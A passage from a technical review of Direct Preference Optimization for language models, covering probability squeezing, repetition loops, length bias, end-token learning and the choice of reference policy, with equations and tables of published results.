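| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model trained on both responses was slightly worse before DPO, as expected, but better afterward, although how much better depended on the judge. With Claude 3 as the judge, the advantage was very small after two epochs and clear only after four.

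The changes in probability during DPO also fit the explanation. In the model trained on both responses, other answers lost probability more slowly. The log probability of its most likely tokens dropped sharply when DPO began, because the rejected responses were now among the model's top choices and pushing them down flattened the distribution.

This model had also seen twice as many responses during SFT, which might explain some of its advantage. But the extra responses didn't help before DPO, so any benefit from them depended on DPO.

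The evidence on repetition itself is weaker. Ren's thesis reports that both models still produced some degenerate answers after two epochs of DPO and that the new method reduced the problem "to some extent", but it gives no counts.

The method is also risky if the rejected responses are harmful, because DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from them during SFT. Ren suggests it mainly for pairs in which the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one. For other pairs, developers could run SFT on a range of acceptable alternatives instead, or remove sensitive material from the rejected responses before training on them.

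This result is awkward for a developer who wants to skip SFT, because the remedy for this side effect of DPO was more SFT, using a longer list of example answers that included bad ones.

### Squeezing over a whole training run

An analysis of one training step may not describe what happens over thousands. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), using Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback with SFT and then DPO. They collected the final model's answers to new prompts, then returned to earlier checkpoints and split the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of chosen responses and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. For each part, they calculated whether a small step would make the final answers more or less likely.

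On prompts like those in the training data, Wang and colleagues found that the model moved toward its final answers mostly because training raised the probability of the chosen responses. They found no clear effect from lowering the probability of the rejected ones. If squeezing determined the final answers, lowering the rejected responses should also have moved the model toward them.

The results were different for prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. Lowering the probability of rejected responses moved the model away from its final answers early in training and toward them later. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change. Removing this downward push early in training reduced the model's win rate, so the push was useful even while it moved the model away from its final answers.

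Wang and colleagues then tried a version of DPO that starts by only raising the probability of chosen responses and gradually shifts to only lowering the probability of rejected ones. It had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO on all three models they tested, including Llama 3 8B. If squeezing dominated late training, this schedule should have done badly, because it stops raising the chosen responses just when the rejected ones are least likely.

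These results are good evidence that squeezing is not the main effect of every DPO run. They are weaker evidence about repetition, because the researchers measured win rates and chose settings that kept training stable. A model trained without SFT, or for too long, could behave differently.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, accept that squeezing does harm but blame the way DPO handles easy rejected responses, rather than preference training in general. They argue that the weight on a pair falls too slowly as its margin grows. At a margin of two, for example, the weight is still 0.12. Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's log ratio by a "cooling weight", which is

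$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the rejected response's average log probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets what counts as unlikely, and $\tau$ controls how gradually the weight changes. When the rejected response is already very unlikely, the weight is close to zero, so DPO mostly stops pushing it down.

They tested the new method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes images as well as text. They scored its captions for COCO, a standard set of photographs, using CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. SFT alone scored 136.5, ordinary DPO 136.9 and the new method 142.6. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, SFT scored 71.8, ordinary DPO 71.1 and the new method 74.6.

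These scores don't measure repetition. They also don't isolate the cooling weight's effect, because the new method changes the SFT stage and uses more of the model's own samples as rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues report that, in separate tests, the cooling weight was the main cause of the improvement. They say the new SFT stage keeps rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but the loss they print penalizes the model when those responses become too likely. That loss therefore doesn't support Ren and Sutherland's idea of raising the likelihood of rejected responses during SFT.

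### Training against loops

DPO can also reduce repetition if the rejected responses are themselves repetitive. Cardoso and colleagues did this with five models that transcribe pages of Brazilian Portuguese. After SFT, they had four models transcribe each page and a larger model score the results. They built about 49,000 preference pairs from these transcriptions and the reference text, deliberately keeping looping outputs as rejected responses.

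They tested the models on 496 other pages. An output counted as a loop if it reached the length limit and contained repeated text.

| Model | Before this training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
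| gemma-3-4b-it | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

(For olmOCR-2-7B after DPO, Cardoso and colleagues print 0.40% in one place and 0.60% in another.)

DPO reduced looping in every model, but most of the differences were only a few pages. Nanonets-OCR2-3B, for example, went from eight looping pages to one. The result for gemma-3-4b-it is the most convincing, because its looping pages fell from 80 to 20. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved in four of the models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, it fell from 0.819 to 0.793 on a scale where 1 is a perfect transcription.

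This is compatible with the squeezing effect. Once a model is in a loop, it gives the next repeated token a very high probability. Pushing that token down, like pushing A down in the first example, frees probability for other tokens, including the one that ends the response. The same loss can therefore sharpen a distribution or flatten it, depending on how likely the rejected tokens are.

SFT reduces looping less reliably. It reduced looping in four of the five models but increased it in Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, from three looping pages to 16. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) reports a similar problem in a two-billion-parameter model that transcribes Thai and other languages. The average number of loops on a test set rose from 3.0 to 10.3 after SFT, then fell to 2.3 after GRPO. In *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), reinforcement learning discourages loops directly by giving no reward to any output that exceeds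 the length limit or ends in a repeated fragment.

The equivalent for a base model would be to use its own looping answers as rejected responses. Cardoso and colleagues' results suggest this could work, but all five of their models had already been instruction-tuned, and SFT came before DPO in every run. A base model would also need chosen responses that it could learn to produce, since lowering the probability of a loop doesn't teach the model what to write instead.

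## Why responses grow long and fail to stop

A model stuck in a loop never finishes its answer, but a model can also run on without repeating itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw this in Pythia and Llama models trained with DPO but without SFT. Responses became much longer, and the models invented whole conversations. KTO, also without SFT, kept the average length about the same.

At least three things can lengthen a response. A base model hasn't learned where an answer ends, preference data often favor longer answers, and DPO adds up log ratios over tokens, so a longer response can earn a larger implicit reward. Only the first comes from missing SFT. None of them makes rambling inevitable. KTO's answers stayed short even though it started from the same base models as DPO, used the same data and also adds up log ratios. Unlike DPO, KTO compares each response with a shared reference point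 instead of a second response to the same prompt, but Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't test whether this difference kept its answers short.

### Where an answer ends

Small changes in the probability of the end token can greatly change the length of a response. If a model produces the end token with a probability of 0.5 after each sentence, its responses average two sentences. If that probability drops to 0.05, they average 20.

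In pretraining, the end token marks the end of a document, and some base models don't learn to predict it even there. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a base model that often answered BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly and then continued with irrelevant text. Its developers had left the end token out of the loss during continued pretraining, so the model saw the token between documents but never learned to predict it.

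The chat format adds to the problem. In a transcript, the text most likely to follow an assistant's answer is the user's next message, so a base model that imitates transcripts will write that message too.

SFT normally teaches a model to stop, but a mistake in the training code can prevent this. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) warns against using the same token to end responses and to pad short examples to a common length. Training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the end token, and the model often keeps writing after its summary is complete.

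Both responses in a pair normally finish with the end token, so DPO's effect on stopping depends on their lengths. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, DPO raises the probability of stopping after the long answer and lowers the probability of stopping after the short one. When the chosen responses in the data are usually longer, the model can learn to stop later.

DPO can make a model less likely to end its answer, even after SFT. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogues about autism intervention, measured the probability of the end token at the end of a reference answer and over the steps that followed. After the answer ended, this probability was consistently lower with DPO than with SFT alone. DPO also produced more cases in which the probability never rose above 0.3 or 0.5.

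### Preferences for longer answers

Human annotators and AI judges both tend to favor longer answers. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, and found that when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labeling preference pairs. One uses GPT-4o as the judge, and the other always prefers the response from the larger model. After DPO, the model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the other model's, probably because AI judges favor length.

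However, DPO can lengthen a model's responses by far more than the gap between chosen and rejected responses in the data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. In both cases, the model trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as the responses in the data.

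### The sum over tokens

The implicit reward of a response is a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one response has 50 tokens and another 200, and the policy makes every token in both 5% more likely than the reference policy does. With beta at 0.1, the short response has an implicit reward of 0.24 and the long one 0.98. The loss on the pair is 0.39 if the long response is chosen and 1.12 if the short one is, although the policy raised every token's probability by the same proportion.

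Length magnifies negative rewards as well as positive ones. If every token were 5% less likely instead, the rewards would be −0.26 and −1.03, with the longer response getting the lower reward. The sum therefore favors long responses only when their tokens have become more likely on average.

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO overestimates the reward of long chosen responses, and that pairs containing them then contribute more to the gradient. The second claim is doubtful, because a larger reward margin lowers a pair's weight. A better argument is that the gradient also sums over tokens. A 200-token response contains 199 decisions to continue and one to stop, so raising its probability mostly rewards continuing.

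Lu and colleagues also trained Tulu2-13B, which had already been through SFT, on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. When the chosen response was always the longer one, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, went from 37.2 to 37.9. When the chosen response was always the shorter one, the score fell to 6.0. Length therefore had a large effect on training, though the two sets also contained different prompts and answers.

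Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained models wrote themselves. The bias therefore appears mainly on text unlike the training data, and the sum doesn't automatically reward length.

There is also evidence that biased preferences don't fully explain the added length. Ferrara and colleagues found that MultiPref annotators favored Markdown formatting about as strongly as length. DPO on a half-billion-parameter model made the average answer 96 tokens longer, an increase of a third, but the increase in Markdown use was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. DPO amplified the preference for length more, and the sum over tokens is a plausible cause.

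### How much longer answers become after SFT

The next table shows average response length in tokens when SFT comes first. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) calls some of its models "Base", but these had been through SFT on UltraChat before DPO.

| Model | Study | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B | Lu and colleagues | 262 | 372 | 42% |
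| Llama3-8B | Liu and colleagues | 167 | 235 | 41% |
| Llama2-13B | Liu and colleagues | 220 | 266 | 21% |
| Qwen2-7B | Liu and colleagues | 173 | 204 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Ferrara and colleagues | 289 | 385 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ferrara and colleagues | 310 | 378 | 22% |

DPO thus lengthens answers by roughly a fifth to two-fifths in these models, and it about doubled them in Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, even though all the models had already been through SFT. The increase isn't universal. Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers barely changed in Lu and colleagues' test, going from 421 to 422 tokens, but grew from 326 to 393 in Liu and colleagues' test. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers became shorter on MT-Bench.

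Skipping SFT makes responses even longer and adds invented conversation turns, but it's hard to say how much length it adds because the average combines wordy answers with answers that never end. If 95% of answers have 200 tokens and 5% run to a limit of 2,048, the average is 292 tokens, the same as if every answer had grown from 200 tokens by 46%. Experiments on base models should therefore report the share of answers that reach the limit as well as the average length.

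### Penalizing length

Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, subtracts a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this charge gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(m_\theta+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

The new terms contain no model probabilities, so they only change how much weight each pair gets. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and responses of 50 and 200 tokens, a pair starts with a weight of 0.18 if the longer response is chosen and 0.82 if the shorter one is. Under ordinary DPO, the weight would start at 0.5 in either case.

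On Anthropic's dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer. With the length penalty, the win rate kept improving over two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write more and then fails to learn subtler preferences.

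Later tests in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) were less favorable. R-DPO shortened answers by only about 6% when DPO ran over several rounds, and subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened them by 1%.

Ferrara and colleagues found that R-DPO can overcorrect for length. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, it removed 77% of the length that DPO added to the smaller model's responses and 89% of what DPO added to the larger model's, but the implicit reward favored shorter responses too much. At 0.02, the smaller model's answers fell to 138 tokens and used more Markdown.

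BA-DPO learns the size of the correction from the data. It adds a trainable number to the margin when the chosen response is much longer and subtracts it when the rejected response is much longer. This removed about half of the added length and most or all of the bias in the smaller model's implicit reward. Some of the remaining length may be useful, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

### Averaging, sampling and discounting tokens

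Other methods change the sum itself. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses the average log probability per token, with no reference policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the loss. Write $a_\theta(x,y)$ for this average, which is $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ divided by the number of tokens. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,a_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,a_\theta(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

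The number $\gamma$ sets how far apart the two responses' average log probabilities per token should be. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token response has a total log probability of −5.3 and a 200-token response has a total of −21.1, but both average −0.105 per token. Meng and colleagues report better results than DPO without substantially longer responses.

SimPO can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged only 15 tokens. One answer was just "Sure!" where the preferred response in the data offered to send links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, compared with 33% on Reddit summaries.

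SamPO, Lu and colleagues' method, keeps the log ratios but uses equally many tokens from each response. For responses of 50 and 200 tokens, it picks 50 at random from the longer one:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}}=\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}$$

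The sets $S_w$ and $S_l$ each hold as many sampled positions as the shorter response has tokens. In the earlier example, both responses would have a reward of 0.24. On Tulu2-13B, SamPO cut the average length from 372 tokens with DPO to 339, still well above the 262 after SFT.

SamPO doesn't shorten answers reliably. It cut them from 250 tokens to 113 on Anthropic's dialogues but lengthened them from 54 to 70 on Reddit summaries. Ferrara and colleagues' smaller model wrote 421 tokens with SamPO and 385 with DPO, while their larger model wrote about the same number with either method.

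LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, counts the tokens of the longer response in full up to the length of the shorter one, $\ell$, and discounts the rest:

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\le \ell}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\alpha\sum_{t>\ell}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The loss is otherwise the same as DPO's. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a 200-token response paired with a 50-token one counts as if it had 125 tokens. Liu and colleagues compared the corrections on the same SFT models. These are the results for Llama3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, whose win rate corrects for length:

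| Training | Average tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 167 | 8.40% |
| SFT, then DPO | 235 | 12.58% |
| SFT, then R-DPO | 155 | 12.15% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 194 | 9.96% |
| SFT, then SamPO | 200 | 14.62% |
| SFT, then LD-DPO | 144 | 16.82% |

On all six models in the study, LD-DPO had the highest win rate and produced shorter answers than the SFT model. But Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ and list only one setting for each competing method, so the comparison favors LD-DPO.

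Their explanation is also weaker than their results. It relies on Feng and colleagues' derivative ratio, which doesn't describe how training changes a model. They attribute verbosity mainly to long chosen responses, but discounting only the rejected responses shortened Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers at least as much as discounting only the chosen ones.

### Corrections that teach a model to stop

These corrections all address length bias, but none supplies a missing stop signal. R-DPO and BA-DPO change the weight of a whole pair. SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO can weaken the push toward ending a long chosen response. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected response has 50, SimPO gives each token in the chosen response, including the end token, a quarter of the influence of a token in the rejected one. SamPO leaves out the chosen response's end token three-quarters of the time, and LD-DPO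 multiplies that token's contribution by $\alpha$. The effect reverses when the rejected response is longer.

These methods may still reduce a base model's bias toward long answers. But Park, Lu, Liu, Ferrara and their colleagues all started from models that had been through SFT, so their results don't show whether a length correction can stop a base model from inventing the user's next message.

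The direct remedy is SFT with the end token in the loss. Preference pairs can also teach stopping if the rejected response runs on and the chosen one ends properly. *GEPARD* (2026) used such pairs to train a speech model because SFT had shown the model no examples of runaway output to avoid. The paper averaged the DPO score over the length of the recording and included the model's decisions about when to stop. This worked partly because the model already produced some good recordings to use as chosen examples, which a base model may rarely do.

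A model can get better at stopping while its answers get longer. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a model trained with SFT and then with DPO, using preference pairs in which the chosen response was always longer. After DPO, the share of outputs that reached the token limit fell from 24.9% to 12.5%, but the model used more tokens to reason and answer. It also began to ignore an instruction to reply with only the letter of a multiple-choice option. On questions about Hong Kong law, 29 of the larger model's 84 answers didn't start with a letter, and its score fell from 89.29 to 77.38.

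## What changes when the reference policy is a base model

The teams that tried to shorten the answers of DPO-trained models all used a reference policy that could already answer prompts. When developers skip SFT, DPO instead measures every change against the base model, which mostly continues documents. Training also starts from the base model, which is a separate change with different effects.

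### What the optimal policy keeps from its reference

The best policy for the RLHF objective is the reference policy reweighted by reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference. If a base model usually follows a question with more questions, the best policy does the same, unless those questions get a lower reward than an answer.

Preference data rarely determine what reward text other than the two responses should get, because both responses in a pair are normally attempts at an answer. Suppose the base model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.003, the rejected one 0.002 and all other text 0.995. Suppose also that beta is 0.1 and 80% of judges prefer the chosen response. This comparison gives no information about the reward for the other text. If that reward is as low as the rejected response's, the best policy produces the chosen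 response 99.97% of the time. If it is as high as the chosen response's, the figure is 0.3%.

An SFT reference narrows the range of possible outcomes. If it gives the same responses probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, the best policy produces the chosen one at least 37.5% of the time under the same two assumptions.

A base model can also give the chosen response such a low probability that DPO reduces the pair's weight in the gradient too early. Take a chosen response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the base model. To raise each token to 0.8, as an SFT model might, the log ratio between policy and reference must reach 94, which is an implicit reward of 9.4 at a beta of 0.1. But if the rejected response's probability doesn't change, the pair's weight falls below 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. By then, the probability of each chosen token has risen only from 0.50 to 0.58.

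With beta at 0.01, this wouldn't happen, because the chosen response would add only 1.4 to the margin even if its probability rose to 1. A base model may therefore need a much lower beta than an SFT model, but the three teams that compared chat models with and without SFT all ran DPO with beta at 0.1.

### When the reference outweighs the majority

The reference can even reverse a preference when judges disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of them, more than half, prefer response A to response B. Ethayarajh and colleagues set the derivative of the DPO loss to zero and obtained

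$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

The best DPO policy therefore favors B, the minority's choice, whenever

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}>\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of judges prefer A and beta is 0.1, the threshold is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. It drops to $1.5^2$, or 2.25, when beta is 0.5, and rises to about $4 \times 10^{17}$ when beta is 0.01.

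A 58-fold difference is small for whole responses. Two 200-token answers differ by that much if each token is only 2% more probable in one than in the other. Length alone can also produce this difference. If every token has a probability of 0.5, B only needs to be six tokens shorter than A.

The implicit reward still ranks A above B in this situation, so a developer who watches the margin sees nothing wrong. In theory, KTO avoids the problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, with its default weights, a KTO step raises the probability of A relative to B, whichever response the reference model makes more likely. Their proof assumes that A and B are the only possible responses.

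This result depends on contradictory labels, because unanimous labels make the optimal odds infinite. But real training stops well short of the optimum, and at that point the reference policy's ranking is very hard to overturn.

### Wrong rankings that survive training

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and calls this ranking accuracy. Ranking accuracy differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which only measures whether the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are higher than under the reference model.

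Most of the preference-tuned models Chen and colleagues tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, the DPO version of Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly. They used the formula above to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would have achieved from the same reference policy. The median across several values of beta was 99%, so the limit on the optimal policy explains very little of this model's shortfall.

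"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" found that DPO rarely reverses a ranking it inherits from the reference, and proved that even mild errors in the reference can be almost impossible to correct. This is because, when the reference makes the rejected response $K$ times as likely as the chosen one, the ranking flips only if DPO's implicit reward margin exceeds $\beta\ln K$, or equivalently if the loss on that pair falls below $\ln(1+K^{-\beta})$.

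If the reference policy gives the rejected response 58 times the probability of the chosen one, then with a beta of 0.1 the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.51 before the model ranks the chosen response higher, which is easy enough. The gap can be much larger when the responses differ in length. If the chosen response is 72 tokens longer and the reference policy gives every token a probability of 0.5, the log of the probability ratio $K$ is about 50, and the loss must fall to 0.007. The pair's weight in the gradient is then also 0.007, so DPO barely updates the model on it. With a beta of 0.01, the ranking flips at a loss of 0.47, where the weight is still 0.38.

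Much of the poor ranking accuracy comes from length, since chosen responses are usually longer and longer responses have lower total probability. When Chen and colleagues used the average log probability per token instead, Zephyr's accuracy rose from 42% to 54%. Similarly, *SimPO* reports that a model trained with DPO ranked only about half of the pairs in its training data correctly by this average.

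Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses and found that this did not significantly increase ranking accuracy. This makes sense, because SFT on good answers doesn't train the model to compare them with worse ones. Wrong rankings are therefore a weakness of DPO with almost any reference, and skipping SFT is not their main cause.

### Loosening the constraint

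If a high beta stops DPO from correcting the reference policy, the obvious response is to lower beta. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) lowered it for two 7-billion-parameter models that had been through SFT, the Zephyr project's Mistral and Tulu 2. They ran DPO on UltraFeedback and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2. The ranking figures come from UltraFeedback's validation set.

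| Beta | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Tulu 2, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Ranking accuracy rises steadily as beta falls, but answer quality peaks and then drops. At the lowest beta, Tulu 2 ranked the most pairs correctly but could no longer write usable text. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern during training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to its reference, then moved in opposite directions once the model was too far from the reference.

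The failure seems to begin with a few tokens. Liu and colleagues compared each token's average log probability before and after DPO and found that a small group had changed enormously, some by a factor of more than 20,000. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end token's probability had fallen the most. It fell further at lower values of beta, and answers became longer. The constraint applies to whole responses, so it can't prevent an extreme change in one token.

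When DPO starts from a base model, a low beta lets the policy move far enough from the reference to give good answers. But it also makes the end token less likely, and a base model has barely learned to use that token after an answer.

### Choosing a better reference

The DPO loss does not require the reference to be a copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues kept the same two starting models and replaced the reference with a more capable model. The table shows the best AlpacaEval 2 score across the values of beta they tried.

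| Starting model | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral after SFT | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model helped in two of the four cases. Mistral gained four points with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the reference, which is built on the same family of base models. With the same reference, Tulu 2 did worse than before DPO, and it degenerated whenever beta was 0.1 or lower. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 34.40 on the benchmark, compared with 20.55 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but using it as the reference raised Tulu 2's score by less than a point and did not improve Mistral's.

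Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained. This fits the Mistral result well but the Llama result less well, because Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, which has a different tokenizer from Llama 3, and a gain of 0.7 points is too small to be strong evidence. They also had no measure of similarity that a developer could use to predict which references will work.

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a reference that is similar by construction. It first trains an SFT model with DPO or SimPO, then uses the result as the reference for a new DPO run that starts from the original SFT model and uses the same pairs.

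With the new reference, DPO starts a pair at a higher weight if the first round improved its odds, whereas before, every pair started at a weight of one half. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model can learn the pair, and they call the new reference a guide.

On Llama3.2-3B after SFT, ordinary DPO scored 10.5 on AlpacaEval 2. A guide trained with DPO raised this to 12.5, and a guide trained with SimPO raised it to 18.1, compared with 13.1 for SimPO alone. On Qwen2.5-7B after SFT, the DPO guide raised the score from 24.8 to 27.4. Training twice does not explain the whole gain, since two epochs of ordinary DPO reached only 11.0 on the Llama model and 35.2 on its instruction-tuned version, where training with a guide reached 39.3.

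The best beta was also much higher with a guide, at 0.05 instead of 0.005 for the Llama model and 0.2 instead of 0.005 for Qwen. A higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference, which does less harm when the reference already behaves the way the policy should learn to.

However, the guide mostly helped on pairs it had been trained on. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback in half and trained a guide on each half. On the first half, DPO scored 11.6 without a guide, 13.9 with the guide trained on that half and 12.9 with the other guide. On the second half, the corresponding scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8, so neither guide made much difference.

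### Pairs that DPO gives up on too soon

A stronger reference model still ranks many pairs wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three references from the Llama-3-8B family on UltraFeedback: the base model, an SFT version and a version further trained with SimPO. The stronger references ranked the rejected response above the chosen one less often, but even the SimPO version did so in about 45% of pairs.

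When the reference strongly favors the rejected response, DPO can stop correcting the policy while it still favors that response too. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Suppose the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are −30 under the reference and have risen to −10 under the policy. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 2 and the weight on the pair's gradient has fallen to 0.12, but the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one.

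Their method, HyPO, ignores the reference whenever it prefers the rejected response. Writing $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the log odds under the policy and the reference, it replaces the DPO margin with

$$m_{\text{HyPO}}=\beta\big(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\}\big)$$

In the example, the margin becomes −1 and the weight 0.73, so training continues to push. Pairs that the reference ranks correctly are unaffected.

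Yuan and colleagues tested this change to the margin by itself on Llama-3-8B after SFT, keeping all other settings the same as for DPO. Ranking accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 24.3 to 28.8. Their headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained reference and requires a larger gap between the responses. The full version scored 34.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with this model, so the margin change alone accounts for less than half of the gain.

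When the reference policy correctly disagrees with a wrong label, HyPO learns the mistake at full strength, whereas ordinary DPO learns it slowly. A base-model reference would often trigger HyPO's correction, but Yuan and colleagues used the base model only to measure rankings, not as a reference for training.

### Training without a reference

Some losses omit the reference policy. This saves memory and removes the mismatch between the training reward and text generation, which depends only on the policy's own probabilities.

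SimPO is the most successful example. On Mistral 7B after SFT, it scored 21.5 on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 15.1, and 16.6 against 10.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions. But when Pan and colleagues tuned both methods extensively, SimPO was clearly better on models fresh from SFT, while DPO was slightly better on instruction-tuned ones. They suspect the chosen and rejected responses for the instruction-tuned models were closer in length, so SimPO's averaging had less to correct.

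SimPO makes other changes besides removing the reference, so its results don't show the effect of removal alone. Liu and colleagues tested this more cleanly by deleting the reference from the DPO loss and otherwise changing only beta. The four rows show results for the best setting of each loss, with all models trained from the same Mistral SFT model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Average tokens |
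|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| DPO loss without a reference | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| DPO with a reference that doesn't see the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

Without a reference, the model ranked more pairs correctly, but its answers were worse than DPO's and twice as long. Liu and colleagues proved that the loss without a reference corresponds to maximizing reward plus beta times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. In effect, the reference becomes a model that assigns every string the same probability, including gibberish. A base model is a better reference because it assigns higher probability to language than to gibberish.

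The best beta for this loss was 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy prevents degeneration. With a beta that high, a pair also stops contributing much to the gradient almost as soon as the policy ranks it correctly, which limits how far the model can drift.

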